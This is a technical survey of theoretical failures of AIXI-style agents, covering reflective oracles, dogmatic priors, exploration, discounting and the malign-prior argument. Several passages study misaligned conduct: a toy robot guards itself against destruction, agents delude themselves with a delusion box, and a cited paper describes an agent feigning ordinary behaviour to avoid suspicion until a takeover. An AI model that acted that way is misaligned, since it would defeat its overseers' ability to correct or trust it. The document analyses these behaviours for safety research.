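Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its actions still come from outside its own hypothesis class. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about these actions, so they examine the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them. In their environment, each action is 0 or 1, there are no observations, and the reward equals the action.

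For some incomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will copy its action. It might repeatedly give the correct reward a probability of only 0.6. After 20 such steps, the probability it gives the whole sequence of rewards would be at most 0.6^20, or about 0.00004, and would keep falling towards zero. Ordinary AIXI doesn't have this problem because its class includes the hypothesis "copy the action", which keeps a fixed minimum weight whatever the actions are.

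Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if Solomonoff normalisation rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic environment in the class, even when an adversary chooses the actions. The failure in the copying environment must therefore come from missing probability, not from belief in the wrong reward. For instance, the mixture might give the correct reward a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.001, with 0.399 missing. Normalisation raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that their result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

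Another way to define the mixture keeps joint AIXI's hypotheses about actions and percepts but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. This version never falls more than a constant factor below AIXI's own mixture, so it does learn to copy the bit. The copied-bit failure therefore depends on how joint AIXI learns from its own actions, and not only on its hypothesis class.

Neither theorem establishes how joint AIXI behaves when it chooses its own actions. It may never produce the adversary's sequence, in which case the negative result would not apply. The positive result covers only predictions about actions the agent takes, so the agent may still be wrong about a better action it never tries.

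### How a reflective oracle closes the loop

The regress arises because each agent has to finish predicting the other before it can act. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with two programs that play matching pennies and have unlimited computing power and access to each other's code. If each simulates the other, neither finishes. With an ordinary halting oracle, they could predict programs that don't use the oracle, but not each other, because both use it.

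Their solution is a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about machines that may consult the same device. Given a machine M and a number p, the oracle O reports whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(M^O=1)>p&\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=1\\
P(M^O=1)<p&\;\Rightarrow\;O(M,p)=0
\end{aligned}$$

If the probability equals p exactly, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a machine queries the oracle about whether it will itself return 1 with probability above 1/2, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so a random answer is allowed.

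An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let V_0 and V_1 be their values, between 0 and 1, and let E be a machine that returns 1 with probability

$$P(E=1)=\frac{V_1-V_0+1}{2}$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If V_1 is 0.7 and V_0 is 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes action 1. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random. The agent therefore never has to detect ties, the step that makes exact AIXI so hard to approximate.

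In matching pennies, two such agents each show heads or tails with equal probability. More generally, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents play a Nash equilibrium. Each treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment.

Reflective AIXI extends this to an agent that learns over many steps. Its hypothesis class contains the environments that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute, and a machine with the same oracle can also compute the agent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that any Bayesian agent over this class has a grain of truth, even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

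The diagonal argument no longer shows that the agent is outside its own hypothesis class. A hostile environment can use the oracle to determine the agent's action probabilities, but it cannot predict a random choice. If the agent chooses between two actions with equal probability, any prediction of its action has a 1/2 chance of being wrong at each step.

The oracle also divides any missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1. If a machine returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle treats the probability of 1 as some number between 0.3 and 0.5. All environments in the reflective class therefore have probabilities that sum to 1. Using this class puts the agent in its own hypothesis class, but it also means that death can no longer appear as missing probability.

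Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit computable, so an ordinary program can approximate reflective AIXI. Their procedure takes the first k questions and considers only answers whose probabilities are multiples of 2^{−k}. It runs the machines for k steps and discards any set of answers that the results already contradict. It then increases k and tries to extend the remaining sets, backtracking when a set cannot be extended. The answer to each question eventually settles, although the program cannot detect when this has happened.

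### Learning to play against equals

A grain of truth helps an agent predict other agents like itself but does not guarantee that it acts well. Leike and colleagues point out that a Bayes-optimal agent in an unknown game may avoid an action that its prior wrongly treats as dangerous, and so never discover the mistake. They therefore use Thompson sampling, which explores more. With it, for any ε > 0, the probability that each agent's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1.

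In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) complete the result for ordinary Bayesian players. If the players know the rules of a repeated game and see each other's moves, they converge to approximate equilibrium without added exploration. In unknown games, the players still need Thompson sampling, but they can start without knowing that other players exist. Suitable strategies are limit computable in both cases.

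Earlier work had suggested that such results were impossible. Foster and Young showed that if one adds a small random real number to each player's rewards, two actions almost never have exactly the same value. Rational players of matching pennies would then stop randomising, and each would either fail to predict the other or miss an easy chance to win.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes almost all of these random changes to the rewards. The oracle also determines how to fill in the missing probabilities of machines that never answer, so it can make two values exactly equal. The positive result is sound, but it relies on exact ties that random changes to the rewards would break.

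### Agents that predict themselves

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses self-prediction instead of long plans. It has a mixture ξ over environments, like AIXI, and a separate mixture ζ over the policies that it might be following. It picks its next action by the rule

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a Q_{\xi,\zeta}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and then behaves as ζ predicts.

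Suppose the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 6 or enter a room with two buttons, one worth 10 and the other worth 0. AIXI enters because it plans to press the better button. If Self-AIXI gives itself only a 50% chance of pressing the better button, it values the room at 5, so it takes the 6. As its history grows, it may notice that it usually picks the better option. Once it gives itself more than a 60% chance of pressing the better button, it enters the room.

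Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under certain assumptions, including that its own policy is in the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues did not construct such a class, but Wyeth and colleagues did, using a reflective oracle. This doesn't complete the convergence proof, which also requires the agent to behave reasonably after histories its own policy would not produce. Nobody has shown that any combination of policy and environment classes meets that condition.

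Meulemans and colleagues go further and merge the two mixtures. Each of their hypotheses describes a "universe", which generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. Joint AIXI has the same structure, but their hypothesis class also contains the agent. To build this class, they extend the reflective-oracle approach and also prove that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor for universes whose programs can query the predictor.

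A single mixture lets the agent learn that others resemble it. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent believes that its copy will make the same choice as it does with probability q, its expected reward is 2q for cooperating and q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, for defecting. The agent therefore cooperates when q is above 0.75. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always defects, because defecting adds 1 to its reward whatever the other player does.

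Meulemans and colleagues show that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. They also prove that their agents converge to a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about how its choices are connected to those of others. Those beliefs can remain wrong about actions that nobody takes.

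An agent that predicts its own actions also faces a difficulty that AIXI does not. If it is certain that it will not take some action, it can't work out what would follow from that action, because it would have to divide by a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues require every history and action to have a nonzero probability, and note that including a universe that behaves entirely at random is enough to ensure this. But suppose the random universe has a weight of 0.001, and in every other universe the agent is certain to press red. When the agent considers pressing blue, only the random universe allows it, so the agent expects random results. It can now calculate a prediction, but that prediction may have little to do with what the blue button does.

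### Incomputable, or just larger than its hypotheses?

A computable agent can also lie outside its own hypothesis class. AIXItl does, because it needs far more time than it allows any of its hypotheses. It cannot simulate another AIXItl, though it may predict one whose behaviour follows a simpler pattern. Raising t does not help, because AIXItl's own running time rises in proportion.

Reflective AIXI is the opposite case. It belongs to its own hypothesis class, but that class also includes every computable environment with proper probabilities, so Leike and Hutter's hostile environment still rules out a computable version of the agent.

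| Agent | Computable | In its own class |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No |
| AIXItl | Yes | No |
| Reflective AIXI | No | Yes |
| Player that expects only the cooperate-then-defect strategies | Yes | Yes |

Incomputability is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be outside its own hypothesis class. AIXI has no grain of truth in a world with another AIXI because its method of choosing actions is more powerful than any of its hypotheses. Incomputability is one way that an agent's method of choosing can be more powerful than its hypotheses.

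The prediction problem does not require ignorance either, since the two programs in matching pennies know each other's code and still can't both predict correctly without randomising. It also does not require the Cartesian boundary. Joint AIXI weakens that boundary by predicting its own actions, yet remains outside its class. Reflective AIXI can model its equals even though its actions still come from outside its environment, and Meulemans and colleagues class it as a decoupled agent, one that does not treat its policy as part of the world.

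Reflective AIXI keeps the features that caused the other failures. Its environments can contain a machine that runs the same policy, but it still treats its own actions as inputs from outside the environment, so it has no hypothesis in which an anvil stops those inputs. Like the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, it also reads its reward from its percepts, so both can gain reward from a delusion box.

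Putting the agent in its own class may even strengthen Christiano's despair argument. Wyeth replied in part that no program can predict exact AIXI's choices from physics. This part of the reply doesn't apply to reflective AIXI, because an environment with a reflective oracle can predict its choices, except where the agent randomises.

Wyeth and Hutter consider the assumption of unlimited computation the most serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They think it leaves unclear how the agent would treat improvements to its own code. A faster program is no use to an agent that already has all the computation it needs, but it might help a physical agent a great deal.

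The results also depend on which oracle the agents use. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and avoid a crash only if both keep left or both keep right. Either convention is an equilibrium, and Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. If one driver's oracle makes him keep left and the other's makes him keep right, they crash, and the convergence theorems no longer guarantee that they will learn to avoid crashing.

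Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share one oracle. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is easier to defend for an agent that only has to predict itself, because such an agent can use the same oracle for its own behaviour and for its environment.

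## Which oddities come from the prior and the horizon?

An agent can have the true environment in its hypothesis class and still act badly. Either the weights it gives its hypotheses or its horizon can leave it doing almost nothing, because the weights determine which actions look worth trying and the horizon determines how much a discovery is worth.

### A prior that punishes every departure

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, constructed a "dogmatic prior". It makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose, however pointless, by assigning high probability to getting zero reward forever after any deviation.

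Suppose a robot has ten steps left. Idling gives a reward of 0.1 per step, for a total of 1. Working gives 0.6 per step, for a total of 6, unless the robot lives in a ruinous world where its first departure from idling cuts its reward to 0 from that step on. If the robot assigns probability p to the ruinous world, the expected total from working is 6(1 − p). This is less than 1 when p is above 5/6, so the robot idles.

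Idling teaches the robot nothing about p, because it gives a reward of 0.1 in both worlds. With one step left, the robot compares 0.1 with 0.6(1 − p), so the threshold is still 5/6. The threshold is the same with a thousand steps left, because the number of steps multiplies both sides. The robot therefore idles forever, even if work is safe.

Leike and Hutter's general version starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a computable policy π. They add an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and gives a reward of 0 forever once it does anything else. The new mixture is

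$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

The mixture of ν and ξ still gives weight to every environment in ξ, so it counts as a universal prior. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ make the same predictions, so the relative weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε). If values run from 0 to 1, departing from π has a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore follows π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. With ε = 0.05, the agent gives ν a probability of about 0.95 and values a departure at no more than 0.048, so if π is to idle and the agent expects 0.1 from idling, it stays idle.

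They also describe an indifference prior for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Its reference machine treats the first m bits of each program as a key that flips some of the agent's actions before the program reads them. All keys have equal weight, so the agent's choices make no difference to the percepts it expects. Every policy is then optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. This machine is very contrived, because it has no programs of m bits or fewer.

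### What these priors do to AIXI's optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the reward its policy can expect across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI was supposed to be the most intelligent agent by this measure, and it does get the top score if the measure uses the same prior as the agent. But Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the measure uses a different prior. Every computable policy, including doing nothing, also scores almost as high as possible on some version of the measure.

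One of their proofs keeps AIXI fixed and changes the measure used to score it, putting, say, 99.9% of the weight on an environment where the first action decides every later reward. The action AIXI would take leads to a reward of 0 forever, and any other action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival seems to do better overall, some computable environment leads both policies to a point where they choose differently, then rewards the original policy's choice forever and punishes the rival's. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

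One proposal for ruling out the bad machines as unnatural is to require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but this doesn't clearly exclude dogmatic priors. With ε = 0.05, simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about 5 extra bits. To simulate the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one, the extra code mainly has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, and "always idle" is a short policy. Somebody would also have to choose the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural machines by studying how easily each simulates the others, but the stationary distribution he was looking for does not exist.

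The choice of prior matters less for pure prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, notes that different Solomonoff priors converge as the data accumulate. A predictor receives the same data whatever it believes, but AIXI's beliefs determine which data it collects. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can correctly predict that idling will always give a reward of 0.1 without learning what reward it would get from working.

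Wyeth is not troubled by this, because he thinks any prior encodes some knowledge and it is reasonable to avoid an action that looks too risky. Trainers can correct the agent's mistakes by giving it a history that contains the missing evidence. For example, they could make the idle robot work for one step, and the reward of 0.6 would refute the ruinous hypothesis. But this assumes the trainers already know that work is safe.

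### Why AIXI stops exploring

AIXI can stop exploring too early even without a rigged prior. According to Leike and Hutter, Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian agent, which gave up on its doubtful action, illustrates why. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting what it knows before it knows much. It relies on its prior at first, then explores too little to correct the prior's errors.

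Choosing a better machine cannot fully solve this. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal for any ε below 1/4, so no such policy can guarantee, in every environment in the class, that its expected reward will eventually stay within ε of the best available.

Adding exploration can recover some of what is lost. The agent BayesExp alternates between ordinary Bayesian planning and periods of exploration, and its average shortfall tends to zero whichever machine defines the prior. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must sometimes explore even when it expects this to be very dangerous or to lose a lot of reward.

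Thompson sampling gets the idle robot to work without changing its prior. If p is 0.9, each hypothesis the robot draws has a 10% chance of being the safe one, and drawing that one makes the robot work. After 20 draws, the probability that it has tried working is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If work is safe, the robot discovers this and keeps working, but if work is ruinous, there is about an 88% chance that it has ruined itself by then.

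*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the optimal policy. If the agent can always recover from its mistakes, its average loss per step compared with that policy also shrinks to zero. The ruinous world is a trap, so the second guarantee does not cover it.

Kim and Lee's agent AIQI, which predicts its future reward without a model of the environment, uses a simpler method: at each step it takes a random action with a fixed probability τ. With two actions and τ = 0.02, it tries the action it doesn't prefer about once in 100 steps, so it has a 99% chance of trying work within 500 steps. Because the random actions never stop, it still idles about 1% of the time after learning that work is better, and loses an average of 0.005 per step.

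With suitable settings, Kim and Lee's optimality theorem for AIQI holds for any ε above zero, but it requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's class of predictors must contain the true probabilities of its future rewards under its own policy. The class can meet this condition if the agent uses a reflective oracle. Since AIQI differs from AIXI in both planning and exploration, the theorem doesn't show that dropping the model helps. In environment classes where some policy can learn to act optimally from any history, AIXI does so too, even after a history that another policy produced, whereas AIQI may not.

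Kim and Lee use the same proof technique to fill the gap in the theory of Self-AIXI. They prove that Self-AIXI is asymptotically ε-optimal without assuming anything about how it behaves after histories its own policy would not produce.

### Testing the cause of the idling

The idle robot's failure needs only two computable hypotheses, so it doesn't require an incomputable or universal hypothesis class. If we lower p from 0.9 to 0.8, working is worth 1.2 and the robot works. If we leave p at 0.9 but force the robot to explore, it tries working anyway. Idling forever therefore depends on both the weights and the lack of forced exploration. AIμ doesn't have the problem because it knows whether work is safe.

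Removing the agent–world boundary would not help, because an embedded robot with the same beliefs would make the same comparison. Giving the robot a goal outside its percepts would not help either if it expected a departure to ruin that goal too.

A very short horizon can help. If ruin began only after the first step of work, a robot that counted just the next reward would go to work, because 0.6 is more than 0.1. Leike and Hutter make a similar point about predicting a sequence of bits. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. But an AIXI with a horizon of one step succeeds, because it ignores the threat of later punishment.

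Dogmatic priors can affect Bayesian agents with much smaller hypothesis classes than AIXI's. AIXI's universal class adds the difficulty of choosing fair prior weights. Designers with two hypotheses could start with equal odds, but no equally obvious choice exists for all computable environments.

### Could the universal prior favour simulated worlds?

In 2016, Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign" because some of its most probable programs may contain agents with their own aims. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a detailed version of the argument.

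Suppose we use the universal prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and their surroundings. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and then picks out the keyboard. The second may be shorter, because a universe can have simpler starting conditions than a room. It takes vastly longer to run, but the prior counts only a program's length.

Another candidate simulates a different universe with even simpler laws. Intelligent life evolves there and realises that predictors elsewhere use programs like the one running its universe as hypotheses. The inhabitants simulate our world and write the results where they think their program's output is read. Their program keeps its weight as long as its predictions are correct. When a predictor is about to inform an important decision, they change the output to get the outcome they want.

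Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that produces such agents. That is small compared with the data that identify an important decision made with the universal prior, which might contain a million bytes.

One objection is that a program that predicts accurately and then switches to false predictions must be longer than one that stays accurate. Xu replies that the switch needs no extra code, since the inhabitants decide on it themselves. Another objection is that civilisations with different aims would cancel each other out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one especially simple universe might dominate.

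This version of the argument depends on ignoring running time. Suppose the program with the simulated agents is 1,000 bits long and runs for 2^200 steps, while a more direct program is 1,100 bits long and runs for 2^50 steps. If we weight programs by length alone, the first gets 2^100 times as much weight as the second. If we also divide each weight by the running time, the second gets 2^50 times as much as the first.

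In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the agents in the simulated universe face a dilemma. They can influence the universal prior, but they live in a computable world and cannot compute it. They could instead reason about the predictors people actually use, but practical predictors would favour fast programs, so a program that simulates an entire universe would have little influence on them. One reader replied that the agents don't need an exact simulation, just as an expert competing with nine others to advise a government can guess how to win its trust without building a copy of the government.

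AIXItl's time limit would exclude any program that simulates a whole universe and takes more than t steps per cycle. But a reader of Wyeth's work pointed out that such limits usually exclude an exact simulation of our own universe too.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth explains why he now takes the argument more seriously. He originally rejected it because he thought a hypothesis in which somebody simulates our world had to describe both our world and the simulators, so it should be longer than a hypothesis about our world alone. But the universal prior doesn't include the assumption that a predictor runs on a computer. Under this prior, the data might come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The ordinary hypothesis therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from sensors attached to a decision-maker. Much of this information already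 follows from the simulation hypothesis, because simulators would care only about decision-makers.

Suppose our physics takes 500 bits to describe and finding the right sensors takes another 300, for a total of 800. If the simulators' universe takes 600 bits and picking out the right simulation takes 150, the total is 750, so the simulation hypothesis starts with 2^50 times as much weight. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Wyeth says it isn't clear which description is shorter.

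He also lists many conditions the simulators' universe has to meet. It must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly and have a lot of computing power. Its inhabitants must care a lot about influencing other universes, and they may have to coordinate with other simulators. Their hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. If it predicts a 50% chance of interference at each such moment, ten uneventful moments cut its odds by a factor of about 1,000. Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

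If Wyeth's reason is right, the problem comes partly from the Cartesian boundary, because a prior that treated its predictor as part of the world would not penalize the truth in the same way. By contrast, *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the details of Solomonoff induction matter little to the argument and that a more general argument can replace them. In that case, adding a penalty for running time might not be enough to fix the problem. These arguments are all informal, so they are much weaker evidence about AIXI than the theorem on dogmatic priors.

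### When waiting always pays more

An agent can also earn nothing when it knows exactly how its world works. Suppose it can claim a single reward at any time, and the reward is 1 − 1/t if it claims at step t. Claiming at step 2 brings 0.5, and claiming at step 100 brings 0.99. If the agent lives forever and doesn't discount, claiming one step later is always better, so no optimal policy exists. An agent that waits whenever waiting offers more never claims the reward and gets 0, the worst possible result.

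In Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps does best by waiting until step m and then claiming the reward. As m grows, so does the wait, and in the limit the agent never acts. In a similar case from Hutter's original paper on AIXI, an agent with a lifetime of T cycles outputs 0 for r cycles and then 1 for the remaining r², where r + r² = T. It switches after 10 cycles if its lifetime is 110 and after 100 if its lifetime is 10,100. If its lifetime is infinite, it never switches and its total reward is 0. Hutter points out that AIμ fails in the same way, so ignorance of the environment is not the cause.

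Waiting can even leave the agent worse off. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. An agent that expects to live forever keeps maintaining the reservoir and never uses it.

Maximising average reward instead of total reward doesn't solve the problem. Hutter notes that any finite period of bad behaviour leaves the average over an infinite lifetime unchanged, so the agent loses nothing by postponing good behaviour for another million steps.

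Discounting solves this problem. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by γ = 0.9, claiming at step t is worth 0.9^t(1 − 1/t). This is 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent claims at step 4. With γ = 0.999, it waits until step 32. The closer γ is to 1, the longer the agent waits.

### Plans that the agent never carries out

A moving horizon, in which the agent always counts the next H rewards equally, also avoids infinite sums. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) show that it can lead to endless delay for a different reason. Their agent has H = 2 and can claim a reward of 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At step 1, the best plan within its horizon is to wait once and then claim 2/3. But at step 2, its horizon includes the 3/4 available at step 3, so it waits again. At every step it plans to claim the reward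 at the next one, so it never claims any.

This agent has an optimal plan at every moment, unlike the agent with an infinite horizon, but it doesn't stick to it. Lattimore and Hutter call a way of discounting time consistent if the agent never changes its plans merely because time has passed. Let d^k_t be the weight that an agent at step k gives to the reward at step t. They prove that discounting is time consistent in all environments exactly when, for every k, there is a number α_k such that

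$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\quad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

The agent may rescale all its reward weights as it gets older, but it must keep their ratios the same. The moving horizon breaks this rule. At step 1, the agent gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 1 and 0, but at step 2 it gives them weights of 1 and 1. A fixed lifetime keeps the ratios the same because the last step that counts doesn't change. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting, which multiplies the weight by γ for each step of delay, keeps the ratios the same.

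People seem to break the rule as well. Many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. If a reward n days away has a weight of 1/(1 + n), $110 in 31 days is worth about 3.44 and $100 in 30 days about 3.23, while $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55.

Small departures from the rule do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the resulting loss by how much the weights change over time, so rounding errors in a geometric discount won't cause endless delay. They add that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth and rarely run into serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in this way.

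The failure also depends on the agent's mistaken beliefs about what it will do, and *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to this kind of bad planning. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that knows its discounting is inconsistent still has a rational policy, which they find by treating its successive selves as players in a game. In the example with H = 2, each self should claim the reward if it expects the next self to wait, and wait if it expects the next self to claim. The selves therefore alternate, and the agent claims either 1/2 at step 1 or 2/3 at step 2.

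None of these failures requires an incomputable agent. The environments are simple and fully known, and a short program can compare two numbers and wait. The failures could also affect an embedded agent with a goal about the world, such as a robot that wants to serve the best possible wine from a barrel that keeps improving. Replacing the horizon alone with a geometric discount makes the agent act, so the horizon is necessary for these failures. It is also nearly sufficient, although waiting has to lead to better outcomes and the agent has to maximise value over the outcomes its horizon includes.

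### How the horizon affects exploration

Geometric discounting gives the agent less reason to explore. In the two-button example, red pays 4 and blue pays either 10 or 0. If the agent lives forever, discounts geometrically and gives the payment of 10 a probability of 0.02, one test of blue is worthwhile only if

$$0.02\times10+0.98\times4\gamma>4$$

This requires γ to be above about 0.97. An agent with γ = 0.9 acts promptly in the waiting example but never tests the blue button. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for any γ below 1, a Bayes-optimal agent can get permanently stuck on the worse of several options.

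A horizon that grows with the agent's age avoids some of this conflict. Suppose the reward at step t has a weight of 1/t². The weights don't change as the agent gets older, so its plans are time consistent. At step 100, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond step 200, and at step 1,000, about half lies beyond step 2,000. An older agent therefore has more to gain from a discovery.

Leike and Hutter mention a class of environments where a Bayes-optimal agent eventually performs as well as possible without forced exploration, provided its horizon grows without limit. In these environments, the next percept depends only on the current percept and action, and the agent can always get from any state to any other. The ruinous world is outside this class because the agent can never leave it. A robot that assigns this world a probability above 5/6 idles however far ahead it looks.

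## If one assumption is repaired, which failures remain?

The remaining failures are hardest to identify when the repaired assumption is the percept-based goal or the Cartesian boundary, because writers often treat these two as a single fault. In the small example world below, we can change each one separately. We chose its numbers to bring out both faults, so it provides no evidence of how common either one is.

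### Four robots in the same small world

A cleaning robot has ten steps left and picks one plan for all of them. Cleaning gives 0.6 per step in both sensed value and real value, which is the actual improvement in the floor. The delusion box gives a sensed value of 1 per step and a real value of 0. The robot can also smash the computer that runs it, which is in the way of its brush. That would shut the robot down, so both values would be 0 from then on. A dualist robot, whose model places its choices outside the world, instead expects to keep cleaning slightly faster with the obstacle gone, at 0.7 per step for both values.

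Each robot expects these totals over ten steps, by its own goal and its own model:

| Goal | Model | Work | Use the box | Smash the computer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensed value | Dualist | 6 | 10 | 7 | Box |
| Real value | Dualist | 6 | 0 | 7 | Smash |
| Sensed value | Embedded | 6 | 10 | 0 | Box |
| Real value | Embedded | 6 | 0 | 0 | Work |

The robot cleans the floor only if both its goal and its boundary are repaired. If only the goal is repaired, it destroys itself, and if only the boundary is repaired, it stays in the box.

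The original robot also mispredicts what the blow to its computer would do. It would prefer smashing the computer to working, but it expects even more reward from the box, so the mistake never affects its behavior. Someone who repaired the goal and then saw the robot wreck itself might blame the new goal, even though the robot made the same false prediction before the repair.

The result depends on the prediction of 0.7 per step after the blow, which AIXI's definition does not require. If training had taught the dualist robot to expect less than 0.6, the new goal alone would have been enough to make work the better plan. Designers could also add a penalty for a wrecked computer to the goal. With a prediction of 0.7, the penalty must exceed 1 point to make work the better plan, and with 0.9 it must exceed 3 points.

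### A reward seeker that guards itself first

Now suppose the box stands in an exposed place. At each step there, something destroys the computer with probability 0.1 before the reward arrives. The robot can first spend one unpaid step on a barrier that removes the risk. For an embedded robot that wants sensed value, the unguarded and guarded plans are worth

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10}0.9^k\approx 5.9\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0+9\times 1=9$$

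Without the barrier, the danger would make the box slightly worse than ten steps of work. If the robot could also change plans midway, it would work for six steps and use the box for the last four, when it has less to lose, for a total of about 6.7. With the barrier available, it guards itself first and then stays in the box.

The dualist reward seeker skips the barrier. It expects the box to keep delivering reward after the computer breaks, so it values the unguarded plan at 10, but it receives only about 5.9 on average. Repairing the boundary assumption makes this robot better at getting reward and gives it a reason to protect itself, but it cleans no more than before.

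The robot with both repairs would also protect itself if its work were equally dangerous. Building the barrier and then working for nine steps is worth 5.4, compared with about 3.5 for working unprotected. A robot with an accurate model of its computer has a reason to survive whichever goal it has, and the goal determines how it uses the time.

Ring and Orseau needed special conditions to show that a reward seeker behaves exactly like a survival agent. A reward seeker can have a drive to survive under much weaker conditions, as the barrier shows. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds that the agent might gain so much from tampering after a takeover that, until then, it would pursue ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

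### Five repairs and seven failures

The next table applies the same question to the seven puzzles about AIXI. Each column changes one assumption:

- The goal concerns the real world.
- The agent's code is part of the world, which can damage it.
- A reflective oracle puts the agent in its own hypothesis class.
- The agent explores even when it expects no gain.
- The agent discounts geometrically.

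A dagger marks an entry that rests on an informal argument, an example or a special case. "Open" means nobody has shown whether the repair works. The other entries rest on proofs, under the conditions stated earlier for each result.

| Failure | World-based goal | Boundary removed | Agent in its own class | Forced exploration | Geometric discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-destruction | Remains† | Partly gone† | Remains† | Remains | Open |
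| Overconfidence after surviving | Remains | Remains† | Remains† | Remains | Remains |
| Delusion box | Gone if designers specify the goal, can remain if the agent learns it | Remains† | Remains† | Remains† | Remains |
| Harmful self-modification | Remains | Gone if the agent plans realistically | Open | Open | Remains |
| Failure to model equals | Remains† | Remains† | Gone | Remains† | Remains† |
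| Dogmatic inaction | Remains† | Remains† | Remains† | Gone | Remains |
| Endless postponement | Remains† | Remains† | Remains† | Open | Gone |

Removing the agent–world boundary only partly prevents self-destruction, because an embedded agent may still take a fatal gamble, such as the leap at p = 0.7. Harmful self-modification disappears only if the agent also judges the future by its present goal and plans almost perfectly.

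The entry for the delusion box and a world-based goal combines two results. First, Everitt and Hutter prove a simple formal version of Hibbard's claim that an agent with a utility function on the states of its world model has no direct reason to delude itself. The proof needs an extra assumption to exclude goals that value delusion itself. Second, their unrestricted value learner behaves like a reward maximiser.

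Forced exploration prevents the inaction that a dogmatic prior can cause, but the thorough explorers that Cohen and colleagues studied end up destroyed or incapacitated. In a world with traps, no amount of exploration solves both problems.

Of the 35 entries, 18 have a dagger and four are open, so proofs support only 13. The table covers only single repairs. Each of the five assumptions can be repaired or left alone, which gives 32 possible agents, and researchers have studied only a few of those with two or more repairs.

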